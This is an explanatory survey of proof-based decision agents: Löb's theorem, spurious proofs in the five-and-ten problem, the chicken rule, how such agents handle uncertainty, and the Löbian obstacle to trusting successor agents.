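# Proof-based decision agents: whether they can reason under uncertainty, and how far their problems extend to other agents

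## What is a proof-based decision agent?

A proof-based decision agent is a program that chooses what to do by searching for formal proofs. For each available action, it looks for a proof of what follows if it takes that action, then takes the action with the best proved result. Its inventors meant it as a definition, not as usable software, because the search would be far too slow on anything but toy problems. The definition makes precise a question that ordinary decision theory tends to skip, which is what it means to ask what would happen if a deterministic program took an action other than the one it is certain to take.

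Most of the work on these agents dates from 2010 onward and comes from contributors to the forum LessWrong and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). People disagree about two questions. The first is whether results about agents that act on proofs also apply to agents with probabilistic beliefs. The second concerns Troll Bridge, a decision problem in which a proof-based agent refuses to cross a bridge that it could have crossed safely. Some consider this a defect of a few peculiar designs, while others consider it a problem for anything that reasons logically.

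### The logic underneath

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. It has a few axioms about zero, successors, addition and multiplication, plus a principle of induction, and 2 + 2 = 4 is among its theorems. One can also use PA to reason about agents, by coding sentences, proofs and computer programs as numbers. A claim like "this program returns 5" then becomes a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove.

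The same coding lets sentences of arithmetic describe PA's own proofs. Logicians write □X for the arithmetical sentence stating that PA proves X. For example, □(2 + 2 = 4) is true because PA proves that 2 + 2 = 4. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction, such as 0 = 1. PA is consistent if it has no proof of ⊥, which is written ¬□⊥. This is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so one can ask whether PA proves it. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* traces that question to Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper. Gödel's second theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. For example, consider a program that lists every PA-proof and halts when it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does.

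Three facts about □ do nearly all the work in what follows. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the same textbook, lists them:

- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

A fourth principle, □X → X, is missing from the list. A person who trusts PA infers X from "PA proves X", but PA cannot prove □X → X for every X, as a commenter under the forum post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* points out. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that PA can do so only when it also proves X itself: if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where X is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

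Löb's theorem seems wrong to most people at first, so here is the proof. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "□L → X". Suppose PA also proves □X → X.

1. PA proves L → (□L → X), and therefore, by the first two facts, □L → (□□L → □X).
2. PA proves □L → □□L, by the third fact, and therefore □L → □X.
3. Since PA proves □X → X, it proves □L → X.
4. But "□L → X" is equivalent to L. So PA proves L, hence it proves □L, hence it proves X.

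Patrick LaVictoire says, in a passage that MIRI's *New report* (2015) reprints, that this theorem matters to decision theory because it captures the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent does this when it reasons about a world that contains it.

### The agent and its world

The first proof-searching agent of this kind appeared in a forum post by Vladimir Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent is a program A() that returns an action. The world is a program U() that calls A() somewhere inside itself and returns a number, the utility, which measures how well things turned out. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own (a standard trick called quining allows a program to contain its own description), so it has no uncertainty about anything except what it has not yet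 worked out. In outline:

```
A():
    for each action a and each utility u:
        look for a PA-proof of "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest proved u
```

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million in the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. In the program version, the predictor runs A(), so U() calls A() twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. PA proves from the text of U() alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

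Slepnev credits a chain of earlier ideas: Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, then Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) of 2009, then Vladimir Nesov's notion of "ambient control". UDT is the important ancestor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find two separate insights in it. An agent should choose a whole policy, a rule from observations to actions, before taking its observations into account. And what the agent should imagine changing, when it considers an alternative, is the output of its algorithm, wherever in the world that algorithm happens to run. Proof search is an attempt to formalise the second insight. (In all the problems below the agent observes nothing before it acts, so a policy is just an action.)

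Proof search is attractive because it avoids a problem with the usual causal approaches. These draw a graph of the world, cut the node for the agent's action off from its causes and set it by hand, so someone must first identify that node. If copies of the agent are running elsewhere, an updateless version of the graph needs every copy marked as well. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask how anyone would recognise a copy written in another programming language or deliberately obfuscated.

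The proof-based agent skips all this. U() takes no inputs, and nothing in it is marked as the agent's action. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* describes this as the agent controlling a constant program. If U() contains a copy of the agent, and PA can prove that the copy returns whatever A() returns, then the proofs take the copy into account automatically.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a proof-based agent might face an exact copy of itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The agent doesn't need to be told that its opponent is a copy, because PA proves that both players do the same thing. PA therefore proves "A() = cooperate → U() = 2" and "A() = defect → U() = 1", so the agent cooperates.

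Fallenstein (2015), in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, writes the agent more compactly in provability logic, where □ means "PA proves". Agents in this form are called modal UDT, or MUDT. Suppose the agent gets 10 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. Let *a* stand for "the agent takes action 1" and *u* for "the agent gets 10". The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2, so *a* ↔ □(*a* → *u*). The world is described by *u* ↔ *a*. Substituting *a* for *u* gives *a* ↔ □(*a* → *a*). Since *a* → *a* is a tautology, PA proves it, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. The agent's own action appears only inside a □ in its definition, because the agent can reason about the world but cannot run it. Under that condition, a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution up to provable equivalence, and a computer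 can find it.

Fallenstein's version, like most of the literature, idealises the agent by giving it access to an oracle that correctly determines whether PA proves any given sentence. The agent can therefore find out that PA proves X exactly when PA proves X. Slepnev's 2010 agent had no oracle and searched for proofs only up to some maximum length, which is more realistic but messier.

### Five dollars or ten

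Now give an agent the easiest choice imaginable. A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill lie on the table, it may take one, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use an agent that looks for a reason to take the 5 and takes the 10 if it finds none:

```
A():
    look for a PA-proof of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y from {0, 5, 10} and x greater than y
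    if one exists, return 5; if not, return 10

U():
    return A()
```

The search succeeds and the agent takes the 5, even though taking 10 would be better.

Let X be the sentence "taking 5 gives 5, and taking 10 gives 0", or formally (A() = 5 → U() = 5) ∧ (A() = 10 → U() = 0). We can carry out the following argument about the two programs in PA.

1. Suppose □X, that is, suppose PA proves X.
2. Then the agent's search succeeds, with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent returns 5. So A() = 5.
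3. The world pays whatever the agent takes, so U() = 5. The first half of X is true.
4. Since A() = 5, the statement A() = 10 is false. An implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion, so "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true. That is the second half of X.
5. So X is true.

Every step follows from the source code, so PA can carry out the whole argument and prove □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X. The agent finds this proof and takes 5 dollars.

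PA has not proved anything false here. X is true because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and the claim about the 10 is true because its premise is false. The agent goes wrong by reading "A() = 10 → U() = 0" as "if I took the 10, I would get nothing", when the formula means only that the agent doesn't both take the 10 and get something other than nothing.

Demski and Garrabrant call a proof spurious if it validly shows that an action has a bad result, but is available only because the proof itself makes the agent avoid that action. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger, and builds an agent that accepts proofs from outside and checks that they are valid before acting. A malicious supplier can still mislead this agent, because spurious proofs are valid and pass the check.

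A cruder agent shows the mechanism more simply. The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes one with a good option and a terrible one, which follows the rule "if I can prove that I will take the terrible option, I take it; otherwise I take the good one". Its code makes "if PA proves that it takes the terrible option, it does" provable in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the agent takes the terrible option, so it does. Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but the agent with the two bills contains it implicitly, since a proof that it takes the 5 is easily turned into a proof of X.

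Many readers suspect that the Löb step is invalid. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to Step 2, which infers from "PA proves X" that the agent acts on X. A real search goes through proofs in some order and stops at the first one that determines an action. It might find a proof that the 10 is better before it finds a proof of X, in which case the agent takes the 10 and never acts on X. To get □X → X, the argument would have to show that no such proof comes first, and the post questions whether the agent can show this about itself.

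The objection fails against the agent above because that agent never looks for proofs in favour of taking the 10. Every proof its search can find leads to the same action, so no proof for a different action can come first. With an oracle (or a long enough search, for which a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length exists), step 2 needs only provability. The argument uses □X → X only for this one sentence, where it holds because of what the agent's code does when it finds a proof of X, so the agent need not trust PA in general. The critic can still fairly reply that an agent built to look only for reasons to take the 5 has been set up to fail. Demski and Garrabrant concede this, writing that they "slightly cheated".

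The objection exposes a real gap in the derivation when the agent treats the two bills alike and acts on whatever it proves first. Two lines go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof". In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) stars these lines and notes that they cannot always hold. If they did, the same argument with the bills swapped would show that the agent also takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent. The lines do hold when PA can prove enough about the order of the search.

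Suppose, for instance, that the agent considers possible utilities one at a time for each bill and keeps the first that it can prove. For the 10 it starts by trying 0, and for the 5 it starts by trying 5. If PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then PA refutes taking the 10, so it proves "A() = 10 → U() = 0". The agent then records 0 for the 10 and 5 for the 5, and takes the 5. PA can therefore prove "if PA proves that the agent takes the 5, then it does". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the 5, and so the agent takes it. This result depends on the order in which the agent tries the utilities.

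Looking for short proofs first helps in a world this simple, because the honest proofs are very short. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this approach is fragile. If U() is replaced with a program that provably behaves the same but is harder to analyse, the honest proofs get longer while the spurious one barely grows, since it doesn't involve working out what the program does with a 10. The critic is right that the failure depends on the search. But a designer who picks an off-the-shelf theorem prover has usually not considered that its search order can affect what the agent does.

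Experience doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent takes the 5, receives 5 as predicted, and never sees what the 10 would have brought. People seem to avoid this mistake, but Demski suggests, in the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), that they may hold equally absurd beliefs about the option they reject. Someone sure of taking the 10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the 5," which is harmless because the 5 really is worse.

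### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov proposed a fix in 2011. The agent first checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If PA does, the agent immediately takes that action. This is called the chicken rule, from the phrase "playing chicken with the universe", and the agent in Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, uses it. If no action triggers the rule, the agent looks for a provable utility for each action and picks the action with the highest.

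In the example of the two bills, the chicken rule rules out spurious proofs if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. From the text of U(), PA proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10". If PA also proved the spurious "A() = 10 → U() = 0", it would follow that A() ≠ 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10 (or the 5, if PA also proves A() ≠ 5 and the agent checks that first). Either way, the agent would do something that PA proved it would not do, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Since a sound PA cannot do this, there is no spurious proof, and the agent finds the correct value for each bill and takes the 10.

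The argument requires PA to be sound, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Slepnev's post originally said "consistent", and a reader corrected it. The argument is also made outside PA, because PA cannot prove that there are no spurious proofs. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, so a proof that PA fails to prove some particular sentence would also prove that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. The agent is therefore safe from spurious proofs but cannot prove that it is, and the later Troll Bridge problem relies on this gap.

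An explicit rule is unnecessary. In *Two Attempts*, Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one that PA proves would yield that outcome. Suppose PA proved that the agent would not take some action *a*. A false premise implies anything, so PA would also prove that *a* yields the best outcome, and the agent would find that proof on its first pass and take *a*. Since PA is sound, this can't happen. The agent can skip *a* only if it first reaches another action that PA proves yields the best outcome, in which case it takes that action and does get the best outcome. Because the search starts with the best outcome, the same principle that trapped the earlier agent protects this one.

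With the two bills, the agent first asks which action yields 10. If it checks the ten-dollar bill before the five, it proves that taking the 10 yields 10 and stops searching. PA can prove that the agent does this, so it also proves that the agent will not take the 5, and hence the absurd conclusion that taking the 5 would yield 10. This does no harm, because the agent has already taken the 10. The best-first agent therefore doesn't need PA to be unable to prove which action it will take, as the chicken rule does. It only needs any spurious proofs to make an action look better than it is, never worse. Slepnev's original agent of 2010, which took the action with the highest utility it could prove, relied on the same effect, and Slepnev explained why it worked in essentially the same way.

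Benson-Tilsen shows that, for agents that keep the first utility they prove for each action, only starting each action's search at the best possible outcome guarantees the best available result in every world. With any other search order, there is some world in which the agent passes over a better action because of a spurious proof.

Neither version has satisfied its own authors. Benson-Tilsen objects that the chicken rule makes the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and questions whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Garrabrant points out, in the discussion under the *Decision Theory* post, that the rule assumes a prover that derives every consequence of what it has proved. A less thorough prover might output "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever outputting "I take the 5". The rule would then not trigger, and the circular Löbian argument would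 still go through. Probabilistic forms of the rule have their own problems.

The chicken rule also protects only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the best-first procedure to a different program, one that always outputs "Low", in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. PA proves that the program never outputs Medium, so it proves that outputting Medium would yield 3, and if the procedure considers Medium before High, it names Medium as the best choice. The chicken rule cannot help here, because the program outputs Low whatever is proved about it. This failure seems the strongest reason to doubt that "A() = a → U() = u" captures what "would" means. The rule stops the agent from acting on bad conditionals about itself, but it leaves open what makes a conditional good.

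### Conditional and counterfactual expectation

Agents that hold probabilities face the same question when they calculate the expected utility of an action. The conditional expectation of an action is the utility an agent expects given the information that it takes the action. It is the sum of each possible utility *u* multiplied by P(U = u | A = a), which is P(U = u and A = a) divided by P(A = a). Evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the action with the highest conditional expectation. The counterfactual expectation of an action is the utility the agent thinks the action would bring about. Causal decision theory (CDT), in the broad sense, picks the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, however that is computed. The standard version of CDT computes it by disconnecting a node in a causal graph from its causes and setting the node's value.

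The two expectations can differ. Against an exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an EDT agent expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. A standard CDT agent treats the copy's move as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. It expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The proof-based agent behaves like the EDT agent here, and its arrow is closely related to conditional probability. Both break down when an action is ruled out. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, then for every utility it also proves that the action implies that utility. If an EDT agent becomes certain that it will not take an action, P(A = a) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

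## How much uncertainty can an agent handle if it acts only on proofs?

The agents described so far know the full source code of their world, and nothing in that world happens by chance. Benson-Tilsen assumes this explicitly. People nearly always decide without knowing how things will turn out, so the relevance of such agents to ordinary decisions depends on which kinds of uncertainty they can handle. An agent that acts on proofs copes well with a lottery, worse with a calculation it has not finished, and worst with the question of whether its own axioms are consistent.

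### Lotteries

Suppose a ticket costs 2 and pays 10 with probability 0.3. Nobody can prove that the ticket will win or that it will lose, so an agent that looks for a proof of its final payoff (8 or −2) finds none. This is why Soares and Fallenstein warn that proof-based UDT runs into trouble in environments that involve chance.

The trouble goes away if U() returns the expected utility instead of the final payoff:

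```
U():
    if A() = buy: return 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (−2)
    else: return 0
```

PA can do this arithmetic. It proves "A() = buy → U() = 1" and "A() = decline → U() = 0", so the agent buys. If the ticket cost 4, PA would prove that buying is worth −1, and the agent would decline. The same method works for larger worlds. If a world involves twenty coin flips, U() can compute the agent's payoff for each of the roughly one million possible sequences and return the average. U() is still a program with no inputs that returns one number, so everything in the previous section applies to it, including the danger of spurious proofs.

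The idea of proving things about expected utility is older than UDT. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite has higher utility than carrying on unchanged. In the main version, utility is the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's lifetime. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial code and how the environment behaves, and they include the ordinary laws of probability. One of Schmidhuber's sample theorems is that, given certain current readings, there is a time step within the next 15,597 at which a particular input will appear with probability above 0.998. Schmidhuber answers the objection that formal proof has no place in an uncertain world by saying that machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about environments that involve chance.

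The axioms don't have to fix the exact probabilities. They can place the true distribution somewhere in a set, and then a proof has to cover the whole set. For example, if the agent knows only that the ticket wins with probability between 0.25 and 0.4, buying is worth between 0.5 and 2, so it can prove that buying beats declining. If the range is 0.1 to 0.4, buying is worth anything from −1 to 2, and the agent can't prove that either choice is better. (Slepnev's agent looks for one exact utility per action, so it would need to look for inequalities instead.)

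The Gödel machine is a precedent for proofs about expectations, but it doesn't use the proof-based agent's logical implication from actions to outcomes. To compare rewriting itself with not rewriting, it evaluates its own state with one bit set directly, much as the causal approach sets the value of a node.

The figure of 0.3 comes from the designer rather than from the agent's own reasoning. In Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced UDT, the designer gives the agent a list of world programs it cares about and, in the simplest case, a fixed probability for each. Dai's agent also gets probabilities from a "mathematical intuition", which estimates how those programs would run if the agent gave a particular output. Proof search replaced only the mathematical intuition, so a designer can still write the fixed probabilities into U().

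A proof-based agent can use evidence either by choosing a policy in advance or by conditioning on what it observes. Suppose half the tickets are red and half are blue. Red ones win with probability 0.5 and blue ones with probability 0.1, so a ticket of unknown colour still wins with probability 0.3. An agent that chooses a policy compares rules before it looks at the ticket. It can prove that buying regardless of colour is worth 1, buying only red is worth 1.5, and buying only blue is worth −0.5, so it adopts the rule of buying only red. An agent that conditions looks at the ticket first, then proves that buying is worth 3 if it is red and −1 if it is blue, so it also buys only red. The Gödel machine conditions on evidence using an instruction that reads part of its memory, including recent inputs, and adds the contents to the current proof as a theorem.

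The two methods can disagree when someone else is predicting the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who will release a computer virus only if confident that the agent will pay $100 million to disable it. If the agent refuses to pay after the release, it loses at least $150 million. An agent that conditions on the virus being out pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million, and so the blackmailer releases it. An agent that chooses a policy can prove that a policy of refusing means no virus, so it refuses and loses nothing. Both agents can reason by proof, so the disagreement doesn't depend on whether an agent uses proofs or probabilities.

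### Randomness inside the agent

A little randomness in the agent might help it avoid spurious proofs. A spurious proof works by ruling out an action, and PA can't rule out an action that the agent sometimes takes at random. Dmytry, a commenter on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, suggested giving the agent a tiny probability of changing its mind.

Slepnev saw two problems with this. First, "A() = a" would no longer be a logical statement, since the same program could return different actions. The agent could easily avoid this by comparing conditional expected values instead of looking for implications. Second, and more seriously, the answer would depend on whether copies of the agent share one random variable.

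Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, with its two calls to A(), the agent is inclined to take both boxes but picks at random 1% of the time. It then has a 0.5% chance of taking only one.

If both calls use the same random draw, any random error in one also occurs in the other, so the predictor always foresees the agent's choice. The conditional expectation is then 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent should take one box.

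If the calls use separate draws, slips in one are independent of slips in the other. If the agent starts out inclined to take both boxes, there is only a 0.5% chance that the predictor put the million in the box, even when the agent takes just that one. One box is then worth 5,000 on average and both are worth 6,000. If the agent starts out inclined to take one box, the averages are 995,000 and 996,000. In either case, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more, which gives the standard CDT answer.

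A designer who wants the first result has to make the copies share a random variable, which amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. Proof search was attractive because it made that unnecessary. A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* tried to get one-boxing from independent slips by letting their probability approach zero. Slepnev replied that the problem contains two calls to A() and doubted that the argument would work if they slipped independently. The figures above support that doubt, since the gap stays at 1,000 however rare the slips are.

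Soares and Fallenstein have a different worry, that slips carry information of their own. They imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays interfere with its hardware. If it takes the best action, it has been compromised, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. The best action therefore looks bad to the agent, because only cosmic rays would make it take that action.

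Dmytry replied that every physical agent has some uncorrelated noise, so a theory that can't handle noise is no use. But Slepnev had objected to using noise as a cure for spurious proofs. Noise in the world can be handled like any other lottery, by having U() return expected utilities. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, PA proves that taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent treats the output of its own algorithm as a logical fact, and U() accounts for the noise.

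### A distant digit of pi

Now suppose the ticket costs 2 and pays 10 if some very distant binary digit of pi is 1. No chance is involved. Buying is worth either 8 or −2, and PA can prove which, because the digit can be computed in finitely many steps. An agent with an oracle for provability therefore knows whether to buy. But an agent that searches only for proofs up to some maximum length may find neither "A() = buy → U() = 8" nor "A() = buy → U() = −2".

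Slepnev's 2010 agent easily proves that declining is worth 0. It takes the action with the highest value it has proved, so it declines. An agent that gave the digit a 50% chance of being 1 would value the ticket at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3 and buy it.

The proof-based agent looks even worse when it has no proof about any of its options. Suppose it must take one of two free tickets. One pays 10 if a certain distant digit is 1, and the other pays 10 if at least one of the next two digits is 1. An agent that treated the digits like coin flips would value the tickets at 5 and 7.5. Soares and Fallenstein's agent defaults to the first option in its list, so its choice depends on how the designer ordered the tickets.

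A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested counting an action as worth 0 if the agent can't prove the action's utility. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a rule, but was uncomfortable calling the resulting agent optimal. The rule is also arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from every utility shouldn't change an agent's preferences, but under this rule the agent would then buy the pi ticket, because declining would be worth −5 and buying would still count as 0.

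The obvious remedy is to give the agent probabilities for mathematical statements. The difficulty is where they would come from. *Applications of logical uncertainty* uses the example of whether the billionth digit of pi is even. The probability is presumably one half, but the answer already follows from things we believe, and the standard laws of probability require certainty about whatever follows from what is certain. They leave no room for one half. A designer could write 0.5 into U() by hand, as with the lottery, but then the designer has dealt with the uncertainty and the agent has not. (Logical inductors, which came later, are one attempt at a principled answer.)

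Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements doesn't remove the problem of bad conditionals either. In the discussion under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a commenter considers a world where action 1 yields 1000 and action 2 yields 5. If the agent's probability function assigns 99% to both "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and "A() = 2 → U() = 5", the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, so checking the function's accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

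### The agent's own consistency

With the digit of pi, a longer search would eventually settle the matter. No search settles whether PA is consistent, at least not a search for PA-proofs. If PA is sound, it neither proves nor refutes its own consistency. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Sam Eisenstat describes a world where the payoff depends on it:

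```
A():
    look for a PA-proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10"
    if one exists, return 1; if not, return 2

U():
    if A() = 2: return 5
    if PA is inconsistent: return 0
    return 10
```

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, even though PA is consistent and action 1 therefore looks like the way to get 10. This is because PA can't prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10". If it did, the agent would take action 1, and PA could prove that it does by checking the proof the agent found. PA would then prove that U() returns 10, and therefore that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

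This reasoning also works within PA, which proves that if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. So PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0". Eisenstat argues that we should trust the intuition that this would not really happen if the agent took action 1. The Troll Bridge problem relies on a proof much like this one.

PA does not supply a probability for its own consistency, so the designer would have to write one in, as with the lottery. A probability distribution that is certain of every theorem of PA can still give PA's consistency any probability between 0 and 1. If the designer picks 0.99, action 1 is worth 9.9, and an agent that used that figure would take it. But unlike a lottery draw, PA's consistency is connected with what the agent proves. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the sentence that makes Eisenstat's agent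 take action 1. For that agent, taking action 1 is therefore evidence that PA is inconsistent, and a probability fixed in advance ignores this evidence.

### Proofs as a special case of probabilities

Eisenstat has suggested that proof-based UDT is a special case of EDT with a prior over logic, meaning an initial probability for each mathematical statement. On this view, proof-based UDT recommends an action when EDT would recommend it under every reasonable prior, and otherwise gives no advice.

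The priors agree on an action's value when there is a proof of its payoff. Suppose PA proves "A() = a → U() = u", and a prior is certain of whatever PA proves. The prior then gives probability zero to the agent taking *a* and getting anything other than *u*. As long as it gives the agent some chance of taking *a*, the conditional expectation of *a* is exactly *u*. In the lottery, every such prior values the ticket at 1. With the digit of pi, priors constrained only by the proofs found so far can value the ticket at anything from −2 to 8. Since those proofs don't settle the ticket's value, the proof-based agent uses its default.

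Adding probabilities helps a proof-based agent that merely lacks a proof, because it gives the agent a sensible way to choose. But where PA proves a misleading conditional, every reasonable prior must assign that conditional probability 1. Eisenstat concludes that because proof-based UDT gets some counterfactuals wrong, EDT gets them wrong too, whichever reasonable prior it uses. In the example above, if a prior assigns probability 1 to PA's theorems and gives Eisenstat's agent some chance of taking action 1, then the expected utility of action 1 is 0. However, PA's proof depends on the agent's code. An agent that acted on probabilities would have different code, so one would have to show separately that PA proves something similarly misleading about it.

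Opinions differ on whether the more general theory is the less promising one. *Updateless decision theory* quotes Nate Soares as saying that Dai was holding out for an account of counterfactuals based on conditioning in a "logically uncertain distribution". Soares and Fallenstein worried that conditioning on A() = a would bring back EDT's difficulty with actions of probability zero.

Defenders of proof-based models say the models leave out probability on purpose, because this drastic simplification makes the difficulties of an agent reasoning about itself easier to see. Slepnev made a related point in the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. He said the aim was to define mathematically what optimisation is, not yet to build a good optimiser, and that a precise answer suits this aim better than one that relies on the agent's "fuzzy reasoning abilities".

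The Newcomb calculation supports this defence. Adding random slips either left the original question about copies unanswered or required the designer to answer it. The defence is weaker when the agent lacks a belief that it could reasonably hold but can't prove. An agent that acts only on proofs can't use 99% confidence that its own reasoning is consistent, so it can't show what an agent with that confidence would do.

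## Do self-trust and cooperation by proof carry over to probabilistic agents?

Researchers have used proof-based agents mainly to study whether an agent can trust the agents it builds, including later versions of itself, and how two programs that can read each other's source code might cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trust, but it makes the cooperation work. The theorem fails when probabilities replace proofs, which makes trust easier and cooperation harder.

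### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. One such action might be building a successor that follows the same rule. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it keeps building similar or slightly better versions of itself, and says that it "trusts" a successor if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true.

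The successor will act in situations the first agent can't foresee, so the first agent can't check the successor's actions one by one. It has to show in general that the successor will act only after proving the action safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. If both agents use PA, the second part requires PA to prove □X → X for every claim X the successor might prove. By Löb's theorem, PA can do this only for claims it already proves. So the first agent would have to do all the successor's reasoning in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle.

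An agent can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. If an agent uses PA plus axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain PA, but that successor can't approve another one that uses PA. Five layers of such axioms allow five generations of successors, the last of which uses plain PA. An agent that rewrote itself this way would get logically weaker each time, even if every rewrite improved it in other respects.

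### Where the probabilistic proof breaks

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. Armstrong wrote □ₐQ for "Q has probability at least 1 − a". A probabilistic Löb's theorem would then be that, for any a below 1, a system that proves □ₐQ → Q also proves Q.

The usual proof almost works. Suppose the system proves "if P(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q", where P(Q) is the probability the system assigns to Q. As in the usual proof, we construct a self-referential sentence L, this time equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q".

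1. Suppose P(L) ≥ 0.96.
2. L is provably equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q", so this conditional also has a probability of about 0.96 or more.
3. The system knows its own probabilities to within a small margin. Since P(L) ≥ 0.96, it is practically certain that P(L) ≥ 0.95.
4. From steps 2 and 3, P(Q) is at least about 0.96, which is more than 0.9. So Q is true, by the starting assumption.

The system has now proved "if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then Q". In the original proof, the corresponding line is L itself, and Q soon follows. But here L requires Q to be true whenever P(L) is at least 0.95, and the argument doesn't cover probabilities between 0.95 and 0.96, so the system hasn't proved L. This gap comes from step 3, the counterpart of PA proving □X → □□X. A smaller margin would narrow the gap, but it would remain for any margin above zero.

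A counterexample shows that no proof can avoid this gap for a consistent system that can prove that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Let F be a contradiction. The system proves not-F, so it can prove that not-F has a probability above 0.99, and therefore that F has a probability below 0.01. This refutes "P(F) ≥ 0.9", and a false premise implies anything, so the system proves "if P(F) ≥ 0.9, then F". If the probabilistic theorem held, the system would also prove F and be inconsistent.

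The corresponding argument doesn't work in PA, because PA can't prove that it has no proof of a contradiction, whereas the probabilistic system can prove that it gives contradictions a low probability. The counterexample also explains why the margin in step 3 can't be zero. If it were, the proof of the theorem would work, and the system would be inconsistent.

### How well can a system know its own probabilities?

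The liar paradox gives another reason for the margin. Let λ be the sentence "P(λ) < 0.5", and suppose the system gives probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities and 0 to every false one. Then no value of P(λ) is consistent. If P(λ) were below 0.5, λ would be true, so its probability would have to be 1. If P(λ) were 0.5 or more, λ would be false, so its probability would have to be 0.

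Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way around this in 2013. Their reflection principle requires only that, for any rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, the system gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b". Under this principle P(λ) is exactly 0.5. The system is certain that P(λ) lies within any interval around 0.5, such as 0.499 to 0.501, however narrow, but it is uncertain whether P(λ) is below 0.5. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences.

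Yudkowsky explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the argument shows such probabilities should exist, but not how to compute them. Kumar (2023) points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that no program can compute them. However, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave an algorithm in *Logical Induction* that assigns probabilities to every arithmetical statement, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time.

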